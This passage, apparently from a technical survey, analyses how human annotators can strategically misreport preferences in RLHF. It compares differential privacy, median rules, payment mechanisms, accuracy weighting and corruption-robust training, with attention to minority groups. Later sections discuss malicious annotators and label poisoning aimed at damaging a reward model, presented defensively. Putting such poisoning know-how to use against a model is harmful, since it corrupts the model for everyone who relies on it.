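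In one calculation, Feldman draws 50,000 examples from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites experiments on images and text that support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets.

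Feldman's argument probably applies less well to preferences, because it requires that the label on a rare example is more likely right than wrong. An unusual answer from a single annotator may come from a rare need, a careless click, or a lie. The developer can't tell which from one person's data, and a cap that blocks the lie also blocks the rare need.

### Does better tuning close the gap?

De Oliveira and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the unequal losses arise mainly because researchers reuse settings chosen for non-private training. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this on six datasets at ε = 5 in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*. With reused settings, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four datasets. Choosing the settings for private training narrowed the gap on three, but eliminated the effect of privacy on only one.

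Whether privacy widened the gap between groups also depended on the measure. On census income data, it widened the gap in accuracy but not the gap in how well the model ranked high earners above low earners. Demelius and colleagues also cite earlier work in which very strong privacy made groups more equal because it made the model more random for everyone.

Every extra tuning run also raises the cap on gains from lying. Demelius and colleagues tried 384 private settings on each of their smaller datasets. At ε = 0.1 per setting, that would raise the cap from 0.05 to about 0.67. Methods that randomise the number of runs and reveal only the best result raise it much less, though they may miss the best settings.

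Changing the algorithm may help more reliably. Zhao and colleagues set a floor below which the clipping limit cannot fall. On two image datasets, this raised accuracy on the worst-recognised class by more than 10 percentage points compared with adaptive clipping without a floor, and by 5 points compared with a constant limit. One dataset had equal numbers of examples in every class, so the gains there went to classes that are hard to tell apart, such as coats and pullovers. The method doesn't require data on group membership, so it gives nobody a reason to lie about it. Tracking the gradients to adjust the limit uses some of the privacy budget, but with their settings it uses only as much as reducing the noise by half a percent would.

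Group size alone is a poor predictor of which groups the cap harms. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026), a study of private image generators, found that the harm varied substantially across demographic groups and visual attributes.

### Evidence from opinion surveys

These experiments classified images and personal records, where each case has a correct label. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) come closer to preference learning in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*. In their main experiment, they trained language models to predict answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey. They used the median answer as the label, which removed most minority opinions before they applied any privacy method.

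In a second experiment, which kept more of the disagreement, Qi and colleagues trained a model on sampled answers from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered multiple-choice questions. They then compared the model's answer probabilities with the human ones. With a large ε, and therefore little noise, the model was overconfident, giving its top answer an average probability of 0.75 when the target was 0.58. Under strong privacy, that average fell below 0.51, which they describe as better preserving the diversity of responses.

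Much of this diversity could be noise. With four possible answers and ε = 1, randomised response keeps an answer 47.5% of the time and replaces it with each of the others 17.5% of the time. An opinion that 2% of people hold would then make up 18.1% of the labels, and an opinion that nobody holds would make up 17.5%. The model's answers became more varied but further from the human ones. The total variation distance was 0.29 at ε = 1, compared with 0.18 both at ε = 10 and without privacy.

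Qi and colleagues did not measure accuracy separately for minority opinions. Their guarantee also covers one answer at a time, so a respondent's total ε grows with the number of questions they answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a small group when ε is low enough to discourage lying.

### Recruiting more people

The most direct remedy is to recruit more members of the small group. If the developer adds 180 low-income students to the original 20, the limit on the group rises from 0.10 to 0.76 at ε = 0.01, and practically disappears at ε = 0.1. Each person's guarantee stays the same. The limit depends on the number of people, so asking the original 20 for more comparisons would not raise it.

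The group would then be 17% of the annotators. A developer who wants it to count for only 2%, its share of users, could give each student a tenth of the usual weight. But if the noise stays the same, 200 people at a tenth of the weight have the same total influence as 20 people at full weight, and the limit returns to 0.10. To keep the benefit, the developer has to leave the group over-represented or recruit ten times as many people from every group.

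Over-representation also gives outsiders a reason to join. Someone who wants the chatbot to promote a particular lender could claim a low income to get one of the 180 places. At ε = 0.1, the cap still limits one false member to shifting the outcome by 0.05, but 20 of them could shift it by up to 0.76. The developer could ask for proof, such as a financial aid letter, but some of the students it most needs may be unwilling to provide one.

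### Giving some people more weight

A developer could instead count each of the same 20 students ten times. If the noise stays the same, each student's ε rises from 0.1 to 1, and the cap on what each could gain by lying rises from 0.05 to 0.46. If the developer adds ten times as much noise to bring the cap back to 0.05, the group's limit returns to 0.76 and everyone else's influence falls to a tenth. Weighting can shift influence between groups, but the formula still limits how much 20 people can have at a given ε.

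Bagdasaryan and colleagues warn that over-weighting a group, or sampling its data more often, invalidates the usual privacy calculation. Some researchers propose setting a higher clipping limit for one group. If the noise is not adjusted, this has a similar effect on incentives, because each person in that group can move the model further. Anyone who falsely claims membership gets the same advantage, so the incentive to lie about membership may be much stronger than the incentive to lie about preferences was.

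### Separate reward models

With a separate reward model for each group, the majority no longer outweighs the minority during training. If the groups are fixed and don't overlap, each annotator affects only one model and the total ε does not increase. If people declare their own group, a false declaration moves their data from one dataset to another, which affects two models and weakens the guarantee from ε to 2ε. To keep the cap at 0.05, the developer has to train each model at about ε = 0.05.

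The 20 students are too few for this to work well. By the rates in the previous section, and ignoring constants, a model trained on their 2,000 comparisons would have a sampling error of 0.22. At ε = 0.1, AUP-RLHF would add a privacy error of 1.6, which would make the model worse than one that ignored the data. With 200 students, the sampling error would be 0.07 and the privacy error 0.16.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) recommends using the average reward across types of user when a single policy has to serve everyone. But if the students' model counts for 2% of that average, noise in the majority's model can still outweigh it. Separate models help more if the chatbot can serve each group its own policy. This also discourages some people from pretending to be low-income students, because they would get a chatbot designed for those students, but it would not discourage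 someone who never intends to use the chatbot.

Developers don't always know who belongs to which group, so some methods infer groups from the answers. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses clustering to build separate starting policies for majority and minority users, because an ordinary starting policy tends to reflect majority behaviour and the KL penalty then pulls the trained policy back towards it. Clustering uses the annotators' data, so it has to be private too. Gao and Yang make private clustering easier by first privately reducing the features to the few directions in which the data vary most. This lowers the noise but could discard a feature that matters to only 2% of annotators.

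### Helping the worst-off group

Worst-group training chooses the policy that gives the least satisfied group the highest utility. It would protect the students from the averaging problem, because their loss would matter more than the majority's mild annoyance. But it gives each member of a small group a lot of influence. One person among 1,000 can change the overall average utility by 0.001, while one of the 20 students can change their group's average by 0.05, so a private method needs 50 times as much noise.

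With 8 candidate policies and ε = 0.1, the exponential mechanism's accuracy bound would be 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 1,015 people in the smallest group. Worst-group training therefore needs as many people in every group as an ordinary average needs in the whole panel.

Comparisons create another difficulty because they reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't affect the fit, but that group may no longer appear to be the worst off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that only weighted sums of the groups' rewards give the same best policy under every reward consistent with the data. A worst-group method therefore needs an extra convention, such as measuring each group's improvement over the starting policy, and the choice of convention can change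 which group gets help.

Methods of this kind also create worse incentives. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one of them, MaxMin-RLHF, is not strategyproof. Without privacy, people can gain by joining the worst-off group or by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. If the developer infers groups from answers, ten colluders who give the same strange answers might be treated as a separate group and become the worst off. Privacy would limit their influence, but the noise would also hide the needs of any real group of ten.

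### Protection from organised groups

The cap also protects minorities from being outweighed by prolific annotators. Suppose one annotator submits 5,000 comparisons, while the 20 students submit 100 each. In an ordinary regression, that annotator's answers outnumber the students' by 2.5 to 1. If the developer averages each person's gradients before clipping, the students outnumber the annotator by 20 to 1. This protection comes from treating each person as one unit, and it remains useful even when ε is large.

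Small campaigns are a harder case. Thirty activists who want the chatbot to stop mentioning financial aid could shift the outcome by at most 0.15 at ε = 0.01, but by as much as 0.91 at ε = 0.1. Setting ε to 0.01 would protect the students from the activists, but it would also limit the students' own influence to 0.10.

The cap does not protect a minority against a large majority. At ε = 0.1, $g\varepsilon$ is 98 for the other 980 annotators, so they can move the outcome as far as they like, whether or not they organise. Differential privacy therefore won't keep the grant in if most annotators want to leave it out.

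Distinguishing the activists from the students requires information that is not in the formula. If the 30 activists are three people with ten accounts each, an identity check reduces their limit at ε = 0.1 from 0.91 to 0.15 and leaves the students' limit at 0.76. If they are 30 real people with a sincere objection, they are a minority just as the students are.

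## How median rules, payments and robust training compare

Differential privacy discourages lying by limiting everyone's influence, including that of small groups who report honestly. Other methods leave people more influence and are designed to make lying useless, expensive or harmless. Most depend on stronger assumptions about what annotators want or what policies can achieve.

### What exact strategyproofness costs

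Ada's lie in the first section worked against a rule that maximises total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, the worst-group method from the previous section. In this example, Ada's weights are still (1, 0) and the two responses are the same, but Ben values detail and caution equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2). If both are honest, response *a* is worth 1/2 to each of them, while *b* is worth only 3/8 to Ben, so the policy gives *a*. If Ada claims weights of (1, −1), *a* appears to be worth 0 to her, and the lowest score becomes 0 for *a* and 3/8 for *b*. The policy then gives *b*, which raises Ada's utility to 3/4.

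The worst case for a single liar, described earlier, depends on very unequal stakes. If 999 honest annotators each put a weight of just under 1/999 on the feature they care about, the response they want has a total score of just under 1, so one liar's false weight of 1 can outweigh all of them. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would prevent this, because the honest total would then be about 999. Ada's original lie would still work after scaling.

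An exactly strategyproof rule prevents such lies but can lose just as much welfare. The proof treats voting as a special case of RLHF in which each response has its own feature, so an annotator's weights can express any ranking. Each annotator values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.99 and everything else at close to 0. A strategyproof training method is then also a strategyproof voting rule. If it is deterministic and can select at least three options, it must be a dictatorship, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The welfare loss is large when everyone else ranks the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. With 1,000 annotators, the favourite has a total utility of about 1 and the second choice about 1,000. The rule still selects the favourite, so with $n$ annotators it achieves only about 1/$n$ of the best possible welfare, however many comparisons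 it has.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this to randomised rules with an example in which every annotator has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. Picking a random annotator's favourite again yields about 1/$n$ of the best welfare. The example doesn't cover every randomised rule. A rule that picks a random annotator and tosses a coin between that person's top two options is also strategyproof, and it would select the shared second choice half the time. For that rule to do badly too, the shared option has to be further down everyone's list but still nearly as good as their favourite.

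Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that answers many two-option questions, and assume each person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from each question. If the model answers each question as a randomly drawn annotator would, nobody can gain by lying. But this rule can lose almost all of the available welfare when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. Such extreme disagreement may be rare, since the loss was limited in all four of their datasets of real choices, including one with 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses. Some of those people still did worse than if the model had answered at random.

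The same paper suggests that ordinary pooled training is sometimes hard for one person to manipulate. If the trained model gets the same mix of questions as the annotators and answers with the probabilities it learned, everyone's average utility is the same as if a randomly drawn annotator had answered. Exaggerating always helps an annotator, but only through their own share of the data. If one of 1,000 annotators always chooses a response that they honestly prefer 60% of the time, the model's chance of giving that response rises by 0.04 percentage points. This protection disappears if the developer uses a small KL weight or has the model always give the highest-scoring response, as in Ada's case.

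### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that accepts a small gain from lying in exchange for better welfare. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights that logistic regression fits to one person's answers. The method has five steps:

1. Fit separate weights for each annotator from that person's $m$ comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that probably contains the annotator's true weights. Its size is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$.
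3. Choose one point from each region and take the median of each weight separately. Doing this for every combination of points gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its worst result over that set.
5. Release the policy with the best worst-case score.

The guarantee assumes that the average feature vectors policies can achieve fill a box, so a policy can change one feature without affecting any other. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight. Suppose Ada likes detail. If the median weight on detail is positive, she already gets as much detail as possible. If it is negative, her positive report is above the median, and no other positive number will change the result. Honesty is therefore the best strategy when the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly.

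Ada's original example violates this assumption, because the more detailed response was also less cautious. With such a trade-off, even a median can reward lying. Using the same two responses, suppose the true weights are (1, 0.1) for Ada, (0, 1) for Ben and (0.1, 0) for Cleo. The median weights are 0.1 and 0.1, so *a* beats *b* by 0.1 to 0.075. If Ada reports no interest in caution, the median weight on caution falls to 0 and *b* wins, raising her utility from 0.55 to 0.75. Such trade-offs are common in writing, for example between thoroughness and brevity.

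When the developer has to estimate weights from comparisons, an annotator's weak preference may end up with the wrong sign. Exaggerating makes this less likely, so honesty is only approximately best. The gain from lying is at most of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}z_\pi},$$

where $z_\pi$ is the average feature vector under policy π and $\Sigma_i$ measures how much the responses that annotator $i$ compared differ in each direction. Poor coverage makes κ large, but false labels cannot change it.

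In the running example, with the favourable coverage assumed earlier, κ is about $\sqrt{10}$ and the bound is about 1.0, ignoring constants. Scores run from −1 to 1, so this is half the scale. Reducing the bound to a twentieth of the scale would take 10,000 comparisons from each annotator, or 333 hours at two minutes each. A weaker guarantee, that reporting honestly is nearly the best strategy when everyone else is honest, requires good coverage only for the policy that honest reports would produce.

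The remaining lies may be harmless. Under the box assumption, an annotator may benefit from exaggerating a weight but not from reversing its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same welfare bound for annotators who exaggerate in this way as for honest ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the best average welfare is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac dn}+n\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac dm},$$

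where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is for the difference between a median and an average, and the second is for estimation error. In the running example they are 0.1 and about 1,000, on a scale only 2 wide. Bringing the second down to 0.1 would take 10 billion comparisons per annotator.

The factor of $n$ comes from adding up everyone's estimation errors in the proof. This seems far too pessimistic, since a median cannot move further than the largest change in any one report. With good coverage, using this limit instead would reduce the second term from 1,000 to about 3, which is still too large to guarantee anything with 100 comparisons per person.

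### A three-to-two split

A median can leave a large minority with no influence. Suppose five annotators differ only on whether the college-admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant. Three give it a weight of −0.1 and two give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so mentioning the grant is best for the group. But the median is −0.1, so the policy leaves the grant out. It would still do so if the two gave it a weight of 1,000.

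Recruiting more people in the same proportions wouldn't help, since the median is still −0.1 with 3,000 people against 2,000. This conflicts with the first term of the welfare bound, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The proof treats the population's median and average as equal, which is true of symmetric distributions. But when a minority cares much more than the majority, the median policy can remain far from the best one.

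Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, two people can change the probability of any outcome by at most 0.10, so they would have little influence on a panel of five. For a group of 2,000, there is practically no limit. If each person's weight is the difference between their 0-to-1 ratings of two policies, the policy that mentions the grant leads by 1,700 points in the larger panel, and the exponential mechanism would almost certainly choose it. Privacy therefore restricts groups with few members, while a median can exclude a group of any size that makes up less than half the panel.

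*Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) studies a related problem in which each person has an ideal point and wants the outcome to be close to it. The paper shows that taking the median of each coordinate is optimal among strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike, for three or more people and any number of dimensions.

### Choosing between a median and privacy

The median's bound on the gain from lying shrinks as each annotator gives more comparisons, but not as more annotators are added. Under differential privacy, the developer sets the bound directly through ε, but needs many annotators to keep the noise tolerable. A hospital that consults 15 specialists at length might therefore prefer a median, while a company with 100,000 occasional users might prefer differential privacy.

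The median has no guarantee against coalitions. Suppose policies can set each of two features anywhere from −1 to 1. Ada's weights are 3 and −1, Ben's are −1 and 3, and Cleo's are −1 and −1. The median weight on each feature is −1, so the policy sets both features to −1, and Ada and Ben each get a utility of −2. Ada and Ben can do better by trading votes, as legislators do. If they both report positive weights on both features, the policy sets both features to 1, and each of them gets 2.

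A developer could also combine the two methods. Under the box assumption, choosing a policy amounts to a separate two-way vote on each feature. As an earlier section showed, honesty remains the best strategy in such votes after noise is added, whatever value the noise takes. With 10 features and ε = 0.01 for each, the total ε is 0.1. A feature that 800 annotators like and 200 dislike would then be decided against the majority about 2.5% of the time. Annotators would have to state directly which features they like, because estimating this from comparisons would reintroduce the errors that make exaggeration worthwhile.

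### Making people pay for influence

Payments can remove the gain from lying without adding noise. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of fine-tuning a model. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The developer maximises the total reported value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without payments, a group that places some value on every response, but values them unequally, can always gain by understating the value of the response it likes least.

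The payment rule extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes everyone else. In Ada's original example, an honest report causes Ben no loss, so she pays nothing and keeps her utility of 1/2. If she lies, Ben loses 1/2, so she pays 1/2 for a response worth 3/4 to her and is left with 1/4. In general, a participant's utility after payment equals the value of the developer's whole objective minus an amount that their own report cannot change. Honesty is best because it leads the developer to maximise that objective.

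Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B models with two groups, one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted humour. In a second task, the groups cared about different qualities of a summary. A group that overstated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but its payment rose by more than the better model was worth to it. The researchers chose among a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report. If reported reward models contain errors of up to η, a group of $w$ people can gain at most 2$w$η by lying.

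Calculating a group's exact payment requires training another model without that group, so 1,000 individual annotators would mean 1,000 extra runs. A developer can use models saved during the main run instead, but this loses the strict guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee but can make some payments negative. The payment method doesn't work for worst-group training, because its objective is not a sum of people's utilities.

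Plain VCG also requires the developer to find the exact best policy. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) avoids this with MOSAIC, an auction in which advertisers pay to influence individual chatbot replies. For a question about learning an instrument online, the bidders might be a music school and an instrument shop. MOSAIC draws some candidate replies and picks reply $y_j$ with probability proportional to $q_j e^{(r(y_j)+R_j)/\tau}$, where $q_j$ is a starting weight, $r$ is one advertiser's reported value and $R_j$ is the others' total reported value.

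The auction sets prices by a method called Rochet payments, which keeps honesty best for whatever candidates it draws. To see why, define

$$F(r)=\tau\ln\sum_j q_j e^{(r(y_j)+R_j)/\tau}.$$

The slope of $F$ with respect to $r(y_j)$ is the probability of choosing $y_j$. The payments give an honest advertiser an expected utility of $F(r)$ plus a constant. An advertiser who reports $r'$ gets the height, at the true $r$, of the tangent to $F$ at $r'$, plus the same constant. Because $F$ is convex, its tangents never rise above it, so lying cannot raise the advertiser's expected utility. The exponential mechanism has the same mathematical form, which Huang and Kannan used in 2012 to design payments that make the mechanism exactly strategyproof while keeping it private.

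In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) design a similar rule for annotators who report probabilities instead of single choices. The rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for each annotator and also maximises total welfare.

All three approaches assume that people value outcomes in money and care about the resulting model. That is plausible for advertisers and hospitals, but developers normally pay annotators rather than charge them. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. A low-income student may badly need information about the Pell Grant but be unable to outbid people who find it mildly annoying. Colluders can also profit, as in the second-price auction described earlier, a simple case of VCG.

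Payments can also encourage effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer prediction, which can reward honest judgements when nobody knows the correct answer yet. Simple versions pay people whose answers match each other's. This may suit contractors who would otherwise click at random, but it can also discourage people with unusual views from answering honestly.

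### Giving accurate annotators more weight

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) rewards annotators with influence. In each round, annotators report the probability that one response is better than another, and the developer takes a weighted average of their reports. After releasing the model, the developer observes which responses customers prefer and reduces each annotator's weight in proportion to their mean squared error. An annotator who believes that customers will prefer a response with probability 0.7 expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1, so they expect to keep more weight by reporting honestly.

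Over $T$ rounds, the method's total error exceeds that of the most accurate annotator by order $\sqrt T$. With a plain average or median, the excess can grow in proportion to $T$. Hao and Duan tested this in simulations with randomly generated preferences and outcomes.

Hao and Duan also argue that the median isn't truthful, which appears to contradict the earlier results, but the papers make different assumptions about what annotators want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators want a policy they like. Hao and Duan assume that annotators want as much weight as possible, so under a median each tries to submit the report that the developer will select, whatever its content.

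Accuracy weighting also assumes that customers' choices show which answer is right. Suppose customers prefer the answer that mentions the Pell Grant 40% of the time. An annotator who reports 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24, while a student who always reports 1 has an error of 0.60. With 100 annotators and 100 rounds of similar questions, Hao and Duan's formula would reduce the student's weight to less than a thousandth of the weight given to the annotator who reports 0.4. The student could keep more weight only by predicting what most customers want.

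### Malicious annotators

A strategic annotator lies to get a model they like better, whereas a malicious one wants to damage the model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats both as problems of mechanism design, but removing the strategic annotator's gain from lying doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. Someone who wants a harmful model can buy influence under a payment rule and will vote for harmful features under a median. Under a median, the number of people on the other side limits this attacker. If 600 annotators like a feature and 400 dislike it, an attacker has to take over 100 of the 600 accounts to force a tie.

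The privacy cap also covers malicious annotators, whose utility is the damage they do. At ε = 0.1, one attacker can increase the expected damage by at most 0.05. But an attacker may still find that worthwhile, and may add more accounts to do more damage.

Corruption-robust training assumes that only a small share of the labels are false, for whatever reason, and limits the resulting error. This doesn't necessarily limit what an annotator gains by lying. If a lie raises one annotator's utility by 0.9 and lowers the utility of each of the other 999 by about 0.0009, total welfare hardly changes, so a robust method can still allow the lie.

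In experiments, *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) found that private training resisted attacks better than the theory guaranteed, though its protection failed once attackers controlled enough examples. These experiments tested general prediction methods, not reward models. Bukharin et al. (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, tested a reward-learning method called R³M on robotic control and text generation, and found that it made the learned reward more robust to several kinds of altered preference data. They measured the quality of the reward under false labels, not how much an annotator could gain by supplying them.

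### Combining privacy with robustness

Several papers from 2025 study private training on data that also contains false labels. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) considers an attacker who sees all the comparisons and can then change a fixed share of the labels arbitrarily. Its results cover both RLHF and direct preference optimization. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that the guarantee depends on whether the false labels appear before or after the random flipping that provides privacy.

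With randomised response, false labels can cause more bias if they are introduced after the random flipping, because the correction described earlier magnifies them. Suppose ε = 0.1. If 1% of labels are false before the flipping, they can bias an estimated win rate by about 1 percentage point. If an attacker changes 1% of the labels after the flipping, the correction magnifies the changes twentyfold, and the bias can reach 20 points.

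*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) strengthens earlier guarantees for this combined problem on fixed datasets and adds guarantees for developers who keep collecting comparisons during training. The privacy guarantees in these analyses protect individual labels, not whole annotators, and the analyses count false labels as a share of the total. In the running example, ten colluders could supply 1% of the labels.

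The table compares the main methods, with $k$ as the number of colluders.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Coalitions | Accuracy cost | Effect on minorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator-level differential privacy | Gain at most $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$ | Bounded utility; developer can identify each person | Cap rises to $\tanh(k\varepsilon/2)$ | Noise, which is tolerable only with many annotators | Limits groups with few members |
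| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Gain of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/m}$ | Independent features; many comparisons per person | No guarantee; vote trading can pay | Median may be far from the average | Can leave any group below half with no influence |
| Random annotator answers each question | No gain | Utility adds up over questions | Vote trading can pay, within the group's share of answers | Very large in the worst case; limited in tests | Each group decides its share of answers |
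| VCG payments | No gain if training is exact | People can pay and value outcomes in money | Colluders can profit | No noise, but extra training runs | Influence depends on ability to pay |
| Accuracy weighting | Honesty preserves the most weight | People want weight; customers reveal the right answer | No guarantee | Average excess error shrinks over time | Views that customers don't share lose weight |
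| Corruption-robust training | Limits error, not gain | False labels are a small share | Depends on the colluders' share of labels | Error grows with the share of false labels | Sincere but unusual answers may look false |
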